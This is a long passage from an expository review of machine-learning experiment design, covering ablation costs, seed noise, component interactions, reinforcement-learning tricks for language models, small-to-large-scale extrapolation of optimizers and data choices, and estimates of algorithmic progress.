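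With six parts, a similar design needs 16 of the 64 versions. Even with one seed per version, it estimates each part's average effect by comparing eight results with eight others. At 20 tuning trials per version, this takes 320 runs. Removing one part at a time takes 700 runs and compares only five results with five others. The fractional design therefore gives a more precise estimate with less than half the compute, but it measures a part's average effect across many versions of the system, while the ablation measures the effect of removing that part from the full system.

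A team can also save compute by working in stages. The plan in *CONCORD-Rec* is to test all eight combinations of three parts, then add a fourth part only to the best version and the most informative controls.

### How noise affects an ablation

Measuring an interaction as precisely as a removal effect takes twice as many seeds per version, because an interaction combines four noisy averages instead of two. If single runs have a standard deviation of about 1 point, five seeds per version give a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for a removal effect and 0.9 for an interaction. The 8-point interaction in the example would be obvious at that level of noise, but a 1-point interaction would be indistinguishable from chance.

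In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how misleading results from only a few training runs can be. They studied Atari 100k, a test that gives an agent two to three hours of play to learn each of 26 games. Most papers used three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each, then drew small random samples from those runs to see what researchers with fewer runs would have concluded.

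The usual summary on this test was the median score across games, which took 50 to 100 runs to estimate precisely. Agarwal and colleagues also compared one algorithm with an artificial copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. They needed 25 runs to detect a 25 per cent improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10 per cent improvement. Many effects in ablations are even smaller. One published ranking put the algorithm OTR above DER, but DER was probably better.

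They recommend reporting a range of plausible values instead of a single number. They also prefer the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. It is much less noisy than the median, so a team needs fewer runs, although a handful still leaves considerable uncertainty.

Changing only the seed for the starting parameters misses other sources of noise. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source at a time on five tasks involving images, text and proteins. The choice of training and test examples caused the most variance, and random starting parameters generally caused less than half as much. Automatic tuning, which can end at different settings when repeated with the same budget, caused about as much variance as the starting parameters.

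The 700 runs counted above for the ablation include a new tuning search for every seed. If the team tunes each version once and reuses the settings for all five seeds, it needs only 7 × (20 + 5) = 175 runs. But if the search finds poor settings for one version, all five of that version's scores will be worse than they should be, and running more seeds with those settings won't reveal the problem.

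Bouthillier and colleagues express this with a formula. If single runs have variance v and a correlation of ρ with one another, the average of k runs has a variance of

v/k + ρv(k − 1)/k

If a single run's result has a variance of 1 and the correlation between runs is 0.2, the average of five runs has a variance of 0.36 and the average of a hundred has a variance of 0.21. Adding more runs cannot bring it below 0.2. In the experiments, repeating the training up to 100 times with new starting parameters was at most about as informative as two fully independent repetitions. Also varying the data split, the data order and the other random choices gave more reliable estimates on most tasks, without extra compute. A hundred measurements took 1,070 hours with separate tuning for each, compared with 21 hours when tuning was done only once.

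They also simulated how often researchers would reach the wrong conclusion if they declared a winner whenever the gap between two methods exceeded the typical published improvement. With one run per method, about 10 per cent of comparisons between equally good methods produced a false winner, and about 75 per cent of real improvements went unnoticed. They recommend checking how often the new method wins across many paired runs, which cut false winners to about 5 per cent and missed improvements to about 30 per cent.

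An ablation that removes six parts one at a time involves six comparisons. If each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 26 per cent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* therefore advises correcting for multiple comparisons.

In experiments on large language models, a noise estimate from one project, or even from one measure, is a poor guide to another. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on programming tasks with three seeds per setting, where the standard deviation was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion parameters and at most 0.5 for models with 32 billion. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more across three runs that differed only in the seed than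 it did after any change to the data or recipe, but the length and language of the model's reasoning hardly varied.

### Components of the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues made the best-known measurement of how components interact in language models. They changed the components of a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters one at a time and calculated the compute-equivalent gain of each. A newer activation function gave a gain of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word positions 1.44, and a newer placement of the normalisation step 1.87. They then switched four components back to older versions at the same time. The separate gains implied a combined gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33.

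The same happened when they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The 21.7 includes the step from the LSTM to the early Transformer as a single factor of about 6, so nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the same four components, and this result isn't independent confirmation.

Gundlach and colleagues explain this with a car analogy. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Testing each old part in a modern car would therefore overestimate how much each new part had contributed. Similarly, the removal effects in the worked example added up to 28 when the real gain was 20. Nobody tested adding the four components to an early Transformer, so the measurements don't show that they are less useful there.

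The size of the discrepancy is less certain than its direction. The combined gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, whereas the separate gains come from one small model. Gundlach and colleagues mention in a footnote that individual training runs would give combined gains of 2.7 and 5.9 instead. The gain from the four components would then be only about a quarter below the predicted 3.55. For the whole change from the LSTM, the individual runs would give a prediction of about 7.8 against a measured 5.9. Multiplying the separate gains would therefore overestimate the combined gain by a factor of 1.3, compared with 2.7 when using the fitted curves.

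### Reinforcement-learning tricks for language models

Researchers have collected many tricks for teaching language models mathematics with reinforcement learning, but their papers often give opposite advice. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested several of these tricks in one code base, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others were aligned models, trained further to follow instructions and reason.

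Several tricks helped either base models or aligned models, but not both. One, called clip-higher, raises PPO's upper clipping limit, typically from a 20 per cent increase in a token's probability to 28 per cent. Aligned models improved consistently, while base models gained little or got worse. Another trick gives every token equal weight in the loss, so long answers count for more than short ones. It helped base models, but aligned models usually did better when every answer had equal weight.

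An ablation's result can also depend on the training data. In a popular method called GRPO, the model answers each problem several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four of eight answers are right, each wrong one gets −1. If seven are right, the standard deviation is smaller and the wrong one gets about −2.6. The division can therefore produce very large updates on easy problems, where nearly all answers are right. Liu and colleagues found that leaving out the division made training more stable on easy data and made little difference on hard data, so two teams could ablate this step carefully and reach different conclusions because they trained on different data.

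Liu and colleagues then combined two tricks that had each done well on their own with base models. One gives every token equal weight, and the other normalises with the standard deviation of the whole batch. The combination, which they named Lite PPO, beat both GRPO and DAPO, a popular method with five techniques. In some tests it kept improving where the others peaked and then collapsed.

This comparison shows that a base model can do well with two tricks, but testing whether they help each other would require also running each trick alone. It also doesn't show which of DAPO's techniques did harm, because DAPO differs from the two-trick method in several ways. The published settings list a single seed, and Liu and colleagues warn that other model families may behave differently.

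In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) started with almost no tricks, though they kept clip-higher in their baseline. They trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model in one stage with fixed hyperparameters, and it averaged 54.9 per cent on nine mathematics tests. ProRL-V2, which trained the same model in nine stages, scored 53.1 per cent with about twice the compute. This shows that ProRL-V2's tricks weren't necessary to reach that score, but the two projects differ in too many ways to show that the tricks were useless.

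He and colleagues then added two common tricks to their recipe. One was a penalty for very long answers. The other was a more lenient verifier, the program that marks answers right or wrong, which accepts correct answers that the strict one rejects because of their format. These are the approximate scores on AIME'24:

| | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 55 | Not tested |
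| Length penalty | 50 | 45 |

The penalty lowered the score from 55 to 50, and adding the lenient verifier lowered it to 45. He and his colleagues concluded that both changes made things worse, but they didn't test the lenient verifier without the penalty, so its own effect is unknown. If it would have scored 50 alone, it does the same harm with or without the penalty. If it would have scored 57, it helps unless the penalty is also present. Judging by the length of the main run, this test would have taken roughly 8,000 GPU hours, which may be why they left it out.

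Measurements of entropy, or how varied the model's choices are, suggest how the penalty did its damage. Entropy stayed around 1.2 to 1.4 in the original recipe but fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 with the penalty. The model apparently settled on short answers before it had explored enough alternatives. The penalty's inventors found it useful in DAPO, which He and colleagues take as a sign that the penalty's effect depends on the rest of the recipe. They don't report retuning the recipe around the penalty, so a weaker penalty or a different learning rate might have reduced the damage.

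### How far a result reaches

A well-run ablation supports a narrow claim, such as "in this system, with these settings and at this scale, removing the idea lowered the score from 70 to 60". Claiming that the idea adds 10 points in general requires evidence from other systems.

Ho and colleagues show that such a claim can fail when the simulator changes. They tried the same four kinds of additions on two simulators besides GEOS. On OpenFOAM, which simulates fluids, the final check helped most because the agent often left out required files. On LAMMPS, which simulates molecules, the agent rarely left anything out but often chose wrong values, and most of the gain came from the memory sheet and retrieval, even though retrieval had lowered the score on GEOS.

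Herrmann and colleagues argue that most machine learning experiments are exploratory, meaning that they suggest hypotheses, but that researchers present them as confirmatory. This is true of most ablations, since a team usually runs them on the model and data sets it used to develop the method. To confirm that an idea works more widely, the team would have to say beforehand where it expects the effect to appear, then test it on models and data it didn't use in designing the method.

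## Whether results at small scale predict results at large scale

The biggest difference between a team's test model and the model it wants to build is often size. Whether the small experiment is good enough depends on what the team needs from it. Estimating how much compute an idea will save requires the gain to stay the same size as models grow, while choosing between two methods only requires the better one to stay better. Even if the order is going to change, several small runs may reveal the trend and let the team forecast the change. A small test can be useful for one of these purposes but not another. For example, Zhao and colleagues' smaller models were good for identifying helpful Transformer changes but bad for ranking them.

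### Two methods whose curves cross

Text is partly unpredictable, so training cannot reduce a language model's loss below a certain floor. The part of the loss above this floor is the reducible loss. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to compute, model size or data. In its simplest form, the reducible loss is a power of compute.

Take the smallest run as one unit of compute, C = 1. Suppose method A has a reducible loss of C^-0.05 and method B has 1.1 × C^-0.07. The last column shows B's compute-equivalent gain over A:

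| Compute (C) | Method A | Method B | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.100 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.936 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.797 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.678 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.577 | 5.9 |

Method B starts 10 per cent behind but improves faster. The curves cross where C^0.02 = 1.1, which gives C = 1.1^50, or about 117. Anyone who relies on a single test below that size will choose the wrong method for a large model.

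With runs at C = 1 and C = 10, a team would see B's disadvantage shrink from 10 per cent to 5, and it could extend the trend to the crossing. But small measurement errors change the forecast greatly. Measured disadvantages of 11 and 4 per cent would put the crossing at about C = 40, while 9 and 6 per cent would put it at about C = 1,200. With errors of the same size, replacing the second run with one at C = 100 narrows the range to between C = 75 and C = 230, but that run is nearly as large as the crossing point.

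Forecasts for a single training recipe can work across much larger gaps in compute. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Comparing two methods is harder because the forecast has to get the difference between their losses right, and that difference is usually much smaller than either loss.

### Settings that change with model size

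The example assumes that every run used good settings. But the best learning rate changes with model size, so a method can fall behind in a larger model simply because the team reused the small model's learning rate.

A learning rate that suits a narrow network can make a wider one unstable. A network's width is the number of values each layer passes to the next. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the results. With the Adam optimizer, one training step changes every weight by roughly the same amount whatever the width. These small changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so at the same learning rate, the output of a unit with 4,096 inputs changes about 32 times as much as that of a unit with 128.

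The maximal update parameterization, or muP, is a set of rules that keeps the change in each layer's output about the same at every width. For hidden layers trained with Adam, muP makes the learning rate inversely proportional to width, so a network 32 times as wide gets 1/32 of the learning rate. Yang and colleagues (2022) showed that a team could tune a small model under muP and reuse the settings on a far larger one without retuning.

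Each optimizer needs its own rule. Qiu, Chen and colleagues derived the rules for several newer optimizers, including Muon, in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025). Muon already standardises the size of each update, so its learning rate for hidden layers should stay the same as the network gets wider. Someone who applied Adam's rule to Muon in this example would set the rate 32 times too low, and might conclude that Muon doesn't scale.

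The theory behind muP describes infinitely wide networks, and real networks can behave differently. Under muP, the best learning rate for an optimizer called SOAP still drifted as networks grew wider, until Qiu and colleagues made SOAP process each layer in blocks of a fixed size. Adding layers requires another rule. In larger experiments, Everett and colleagues found that muP can set Adam's learning rate considerably too high, so Qiu and colleagues advise more careful study when width grows more than tenfold.

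Some failures of large models can also be studied in small ones. Wortsman and colleagues (2023) reproduced two instabilities seen in large Transformers by training small Transformers at high learning rates, and the remedies that worked in the large models also worked in the small ones. A small test at the normal learning rate would not have revealed the problem. Raising the rate is therefore a useful extra check that takes little compute, and it might have given some warning about HybridNorm, the normalisation change that failed in Zhao and colleagues' larger models.

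### Whether faster optimizers stay faster

Most language models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, and papers on rival optimizers often report that theirs is 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested AdamW and ten rivals on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3's training recipe. Correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, so a poorly tuned baseline could account for all of a claimed twofold speed-up.

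Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change lowered it that much. The best settings differed a lot between optimizers. Weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion. A full search for every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so the team predicted the best settings at that size from a formula fitted to 12 smaller set-ups.

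The study measured each optimizer's speed by how much more data AdamW needed to reach the same loss. No rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, adjust each layer's weights together as a matrix, whereas AdamW adjusts every weight separately. Their speedup fell from 1.3 or 1.4 times in the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

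Qiu and colleagues used models of similar shapes and sizes and got a different result. They tuned each optimizer on a model of 190 million parameters, then scaled the learning rate using muP and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. With these rules, the matrix-based optimizers Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team left the settings unchanged as models grew, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, its speedup over AdamW fell below 1.1 times at the largest size.

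The way Wen and colleagues scaled Muon's settings may explain part of the decline they saw. They adjusted its learning rate for larger models but not its weight decay, because their smaller tests had shown no need to. Qiu and colleagues found that keeping weight decay constant happens to suit AdamW but can be far from optimal for Muon. Wen and colleagues also ran a full search to check their predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues checked all four of their optimizers in the larger models and found that doubling or halving the learning rate or weight decay didn't help.

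This makes the steady speed-up of 1.4 the more credible result over this range of sizes. But the two studies also used different data and batch sizes, and neither tested models close to the size of today's largest.

The disagreement is small when measured in loss. Qiu and colleagues cite an estimate that language-model loss falls with compute with an exponent as low as 0.05, the same as method A's in the example. At that rate, a 2 per cent change in loss corresponds to roughly a 40 per cent change in compute. The gap between a speed-up of 1.1 and one of 1.4 is therefore about 1.2 per cent of the loss, and a slightly unsuitable learning rate could cause a difference that size.

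Small tests usually differ from large runs in training length as well as model size. A common rule of thumb, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Wen and colleagues found that Muon performed best at one to four times that amount, but SOAP and another optimizer, Kron, overtook it at eight times. Their longest tests, at 16 times the Chinchilla amount, were still much shorter than the training of SmolLM3, which used about 3,700 tokens per parameter, or more than 180 times the Chinchilla amount.

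Batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, also matters. Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that two other optimizers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues suspect this is largely because the most thoroughly tuned of those experiments used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while their own used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier updates, which favours optimizers designed to average out noise. Small batches also suit a laboratory with only a few processors, so limited hardware can influence which method performs best.

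An optimizer that leads early in training may not lead at the end, even when the model size stays the same. Training runs usually lower the learning rate gradually toward the end, and the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times during that phase. A team that stops its tests early to save compute may therefore choose the wrong optimizer for the full run.

### How often small models pick the better data

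Choosing training data is one of the most common uses of small experiments. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often these experiments lead to the right choice. They prepared 25 text collections from sources such as filtered web pages, code and forum posts. On each collection they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU hours.

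The team ranked the collections by the average score of billion-parameter models on ten question-answering tests, and treated this ranking as correct. They then checked, for every pair of collections, whether smaller models produced the same winner. Results from models of 150 million parameters matched for about 80 per cent of the pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Each of these runs used about 2 per cent as much compute as a billion-parameter run.

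Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to models of several sizes. None led to better decisions than testing at a single size with the same compute, although in theory they should have, because a single size can't show whether two curves cross. The curves did seem to cross often, but the team found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. At a billion parameters, the standard deviation of scores across seeds was as high as 2 points for some collections on most tasks. Noise also made the forecasts in the worked example fragile. Running several sizes also uses compute that could have gone to one larger, more reliable test.

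Getting 80 per cent of pairs right is less reassuring for a team that has to choose one collection. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, pointed out that 25 collections form 300 pairs. A ranking that puts the worst collection first and leaves the rest in order gets only 24 pairs wrong, so it is still 92 per cent correct. None of the smaller sizes in *DataDecide* got more than 89 per cent of pairs right.

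That is a worst case, and the actual choices were better. Viola calculated how far a team would have fallen short of the best available score by using the collection that each smaller size ranked first. The shortfall was within one point for 4 of the 13 sizes and more than one point for the other nine. The best and worst collections were 7.6 points apart. Testing the top few collections at a larger scale would reduce this risk, because the best one may be near the top of the small models' ranking without being first.

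The "large" models in this study have a billion parameters, less than seven times as many as the 150-million-parameter models used to predict their results. The 80 per cent figure is therefore good evidence about short extrapolations, but a team planning a model a hundred times larger can't rely on it.

### Gains that grow and gains that reverse

Some methods gain more from compute than others, such as the mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of its network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues treated its compute-equivalent gain as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found a larger gain that grows with compute. One estimated a factor of 7 for runs of 10²² FLOPs, and the other a factor of 20 for runs of only 10²⁰ FLOPs.

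The estimates conflict, since the larger gain is for a hundredth of the compute. They are better evidence that the gain grows with compute than they are for any particular figure. This kind of growth does little harm when choosing between methods, because a small test would underestimate the benefit of a mixture of experts but still favour it as long as the gain at that size exceeded 1. In Gundlach and colleagues' measurements, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with compute.

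Data filtering can show the opposite pattern. Developers usually discard most of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, because much of it is spam, repetition or fragments. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept half of the text, and the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1 per cent. They trained models of various sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times.

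The unfiltered sample went from giving the worst loss with little compute to giving the best with the most compute. This reversal required both a large enough model and long enough training. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version, while a 15-million-parameter model looked unlikely ever to do better on it than on most of the filtered versions.

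Filtering raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it, and a model gains less from each repeat of the same text. Larger models also seem better at learning from poor text without letting it interfere with what they learn from the rest. Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, which still show which words tend to occur together. These documents hurt the smallest model, but most amounts of them eventually helped a model with 330 million parameters.

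The team then tried to forecast how much compute it would take for unfiltered text to beat filtered text across the whole of Common Crawl. They compared unfiltered text with one filtered version, RefinedWeb, in samples of up to 10 billion tokens and recorded the point where the unfiltered text pulled ahead. A model with a billion parameters reached that point after about one pass through the unfiltered text in the smallest sample, three passes in a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten in the largest. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extending these trends to an archive of 240 trillion tokens put the crossover near 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite.

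Two ways of fitting the trend gave similar answers, but both use the same measured crossings, so their agreement is weak evidence that the trend continues. The full archive is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample and probably contains a higher share of duplicate pages. The experiments also left out mixtures of experts, which may be less stable on poor data. The reversal is well supported in these small samples, but the figure of 10³⁰ is a rough guess.

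Small tests that favour filtering are right for models trained today. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes Gemma 3 models of several sizes, each trained on 172 billion tokens from three large web collections. Models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on a random selection of the same size. In that comparison, filtering improved the quality of the text without leaving the models less of it to train on.

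*DataDecide* could not have detected this kind of reversal, because its models all trained on 100 tokens per parameter and even the larger ones never ran short of fresh text. To test whether a filter will stop helping, a small experiment has to reproduce that shortage as well as shrink the model, which Mohri and colleagues did by also shrinking the archive.

### Faster learning and higher ceilings

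In reinforcement learning, a method can win a short test because it learns quickly and lose a long one because it stops improving sooner. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* separates the two effects. Its team, from Meta and several universities, trained language models on mathematics problems and fitted each run's score on unseen problems with an S-shaped curve:

score = R + (A − R) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

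R is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute. M is the compute needed for half of the total gain from R to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With R = 0.3, A = 0.6, M = 3,000 GPU hours and B = 1, the model scores 0.45 after 3,000 hours and 0.525 after 9,000. A change that lowers M lets the model approach the same ceiling with less compute, while raising A makes scores possible that no amount of compute would have produced before.

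Many popular tricks, including length penalties and different ways of normalising rewards, mainly affected speed. A few changes raised the ceiling considerably. For example, computing the model's final layer with more precise arithmetic raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeated runs of the final recipe suggested a margin of error of about 0.02, so this difference is much too large to be noise.

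Two of the helpful changes slowed the model's early progress but raised the score at which it leveled off. One let the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, and the other used larger batches. A team that compared only early scores would have rejected both.

The team avoided this mistake by fitting the curve to the first half of a run and extending it over the second. In the largest test, they used the first 50,000 GPU hours to forecast the scores of a model with 8 billion parameters up to 100,000 hours, and the actual scores stayed close to the forecast. The method also worked for a larger mixture-of-experts model. It is less useful for training recipes that become unstable, because a smooth curve can't predict a collapse.

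Doubling the compute is a much shorter extrapolation than the hundredfold one in the worked example. Each curve also describes a single model, so a forecast from the 8-billion-parameter model doesn't give the ceiling of a larger one. The effect of a change can also depend on the model. With the full recipe in place, going back to less precise arithmetic made little difference to the smaller model but still hurt the mixture of experts.

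### When a lower loss doesn't mean better task scores

People use language models for tasks, so they need forecasts of test scores as well as loss. Magnusson and colleagues used a common two-step approach, which predicts the loss from compute and then the test score from the loss. The curve relating score to loss is usually S-shaped, because scores stay near chance until the model is good enough and level off near the top. A small model that still scores near chance provides almost no information about which method will do better at larger scale.

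Tests differ greatly in how much compute is needed before small-scale results predict large-scale ones. Scores on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, predicted which training data would be better with about 100,000 times less compute than the final models used. Predictions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were hardly better than guessing until the models were almost as large and as fully trained as the final ones.

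Measuring the probability that a small model gives to the correct answer can reveal differences that accuracy misses. The model may give that answer a probability of 20 per cent after training on one collection and 24 per cent after training on another, but get the question wrong both times. When Magnusson and colleagues compared small models using these probabilities, their predictions of which data would make larger models better at two programming tests went from near chance to about 80 per cent correct. This didn't work for two mathematics tests, where they could use the small models to predict the larger models' probabilities but not which data would lead to more correct answers.

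Loss and task scores can also rank methods differently. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Saada and colleagues that filtering with a quality classifier can improve task results without lowering the loss on high-quality text. Mohri and colleagues base their case against filtering mainly on loss, so the point at which filtering stops helping could be different for tasks.

Wen and colleagues found that the optimizers that lowered the loss at 1.2 billion parameters did not improve task scores. AdamW averaged 67.15 per cent over ten tests, Muon 66.98 and NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, 66.70. This is weak evidence that loss and task performance conflict, because a 1.1-times speed-up changes the loss by only about half a per cent. Zhao and colleagues measured noise of about 0.2 points in a similar average for models of the same size, so a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

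In the reinforcement-learning runs with small batches, the model kept improving on unseen problems from the collection it was training on, but its scores on outside tests stopped rising early. The fitted curve describes only problems from that collection, so a forecast based on it could be accurate without showing that the model had stopped improving on other mathematics problems.

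## How much of past progress depended on compute

Gains that change with scale make it hard to interpret past progress and predict future progress. Between 2014 and 2023, the training compute of leading AI models grew roughly a millionfold, while designs, data and training recipes also improved. To separate these contributions, researchers usually estimate how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same performance. They call this saving algorithmic progress and treat it as separate from the growth in compute. Common testing habits can make progress look more or less dependent on compute than it was.

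### One old idea that looks like many new ones

Suppose a new method's compute-equivalent gain, f(C), is 3 when the old method uses C = 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and doubles with every tenfold rise in C. The gain is 6 at 10¹⁹, 12 at 10²⁰ and 192 at 10²⁴. The six tenfold rises from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁴ multiply it by 2⁶, or 64. If compute took seven years to rise that much, the gain grew about 1.8-fold a year.

Nobody had a new idea in those seven years, but if each year's models are compared with the old method, algorithms seem to improve by 80 per cent a year. Forethought describes this error as mistaking the growing advantage of one algorithm for the arrival of new ones. That advantage would stop growing as soon as compute did.

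The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that compute in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, a little slower than in the example. At that pace, the same innovation would seem to improve 1.6-fold a year. The report gives a range of two- to sixfold a year for efficiency gains, so a single old idea of this kind could account for most of the gain at the low end.

### Compute that nobody counts

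Most papers report the compute of the final training run and leave out the search for good settings. Suppose an old method reaches some loss with 4 units of compute. A new method needs only 1 unit, but finding the right settings took 30 trial runs of the same size. The reported gain is fourfold, although finding and using the new method took 31 units. People who later copy the settings do get the full gain, but the figure leaves out the compute used to find them. For SmolLM3, ablations and debugging used 58 per cent as much compute as the main run.

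Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and counting only the small model's compute can leave out an entire training run. In a 2026 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3 per cent of its training compute. This would usually be counted as a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency. But DistilBERT learned from BERT, so producing it the first time took about 103 per cent of BERT's training compute, including BERT's own training.

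Longer training can also be mistaken for a better idea. If an idea makes training 1.2 times as compute-efficient and its inventors train three times as long as the baseline did, the old method needs 3.6 times its original compute to match the result. A reader who overlooks the longer run will attribute the whole 3.6-fold gain to the idea.

### Gains that the usual tests miss

Other habits make progress look more dependent on compute than it was. The Canon layers described earlier, which mix information between neighbouring words, made no clear difference in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu then trained Transformers with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens, using the two best learning rates for each. In all four settings, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on an average of 13 benchmarks. At 8 billion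 parameters, the model with Canon layers reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about 30 per cent fewer tokens. That model also encoded word positions differently, so the saving is the combined effect of both changes.

Someone who added up the gains visible in typical academic experiments would count none from Canon layers, so the layers' improvement would look like a result of the larger runs.

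A hard benchmark can create the same impression by making a skill expensive to measure. Models with 8 billion parameters, each costing about $100,000 to train, can't reliably answer the birth-year questions described earlier. The best Transformers got about 50 per cent right, compared with a third for guessing among the three possible years, and they lost most of that lead when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. This test alone would suggest that comparing how well two designs reason requires even larger runs. But Allen-Zhu's artificial tasks showed differences between the designs in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, so the expense came mostly from learning the skill from ordinary web text.

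Teams trying to score high on a hard benchmark also add compute-heavy tricks that their idea doesn't need. Sapient's puzzle model, for example, trained on many more altered copies of each puzzle than it needed. Allen-Zhu found something similar in two alternatives to the Transformer that keep a memory of fixed size. Gated linear attention adds new information to its memory, while Gated DeltaNet also corrects what it has stored. Gated DeltaNet did better at every size until both had Canon layers, which mix information from neighbouring words. Their average scores were then within 0.3 points of each other, so the correction may have helped mainly by doing the same mixing.

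### The 22,000-fold estimate

The most widely cited measurement of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They ran almost no experiments. Instead, they collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law that improves with time:

loss = A ÷ (N × e^(a × t))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(b × t))^β

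N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the number of years since a reference date. The exponents α and β set how quickly the loss falls as models and data sets grow. The rates a and b describe how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more useful. If b is 0.7, for example, one token is as useful as two were a year earlier. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up to the yearly growth in what the team calls effective compute.

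Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula and judged each by how well it predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The conference version of the paper gives a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months, equivalent to an improvement of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold each year. The median across their formulas, a halving every 7.5 months, gives 14.4 halvings in the nine years from 2014 to 2023, or the famous 22,000-fold reduction in compute.

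Multiplying 22,000 by the millionfold growth in compute gives a 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute, or about 10.3 powers of ten. Compute contributed 6 of those, or about 58 per cent. A separate calculation using Shapley values attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the progress to scaling.

Ho and colleagues qualify the 22,000-fold figure. No comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and they warn that some innovations may work only at large scale. They also can't distinguish better algorithms from better data. Formulas in which the exponents change over time predicted the models left out of the fit almost as well as their preferred formula did. The record is therefore about equally consistent with a steady supply of new ideas and with a few old ideas that improve with scale, although these explanations imply very different things about what would happen if compute stopped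 growing.

The formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this can bias the result, because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, the estimated effect of data includes some of the effect of better methods, and the fit underestimates algorithmic progress. The fit overestimates progress if laboratories with better methods use less data because they can lead the market without collecting more.

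In a simulation where true progress was 45 per cent a year, the estimate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and method quality was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

There is some evidence for the second kind of bias. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The formula divides a yearly coefficient by β to get progress in data efficiency, so a β that is nine times too small could make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this analysis a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute their low value to the size of the models in their data.

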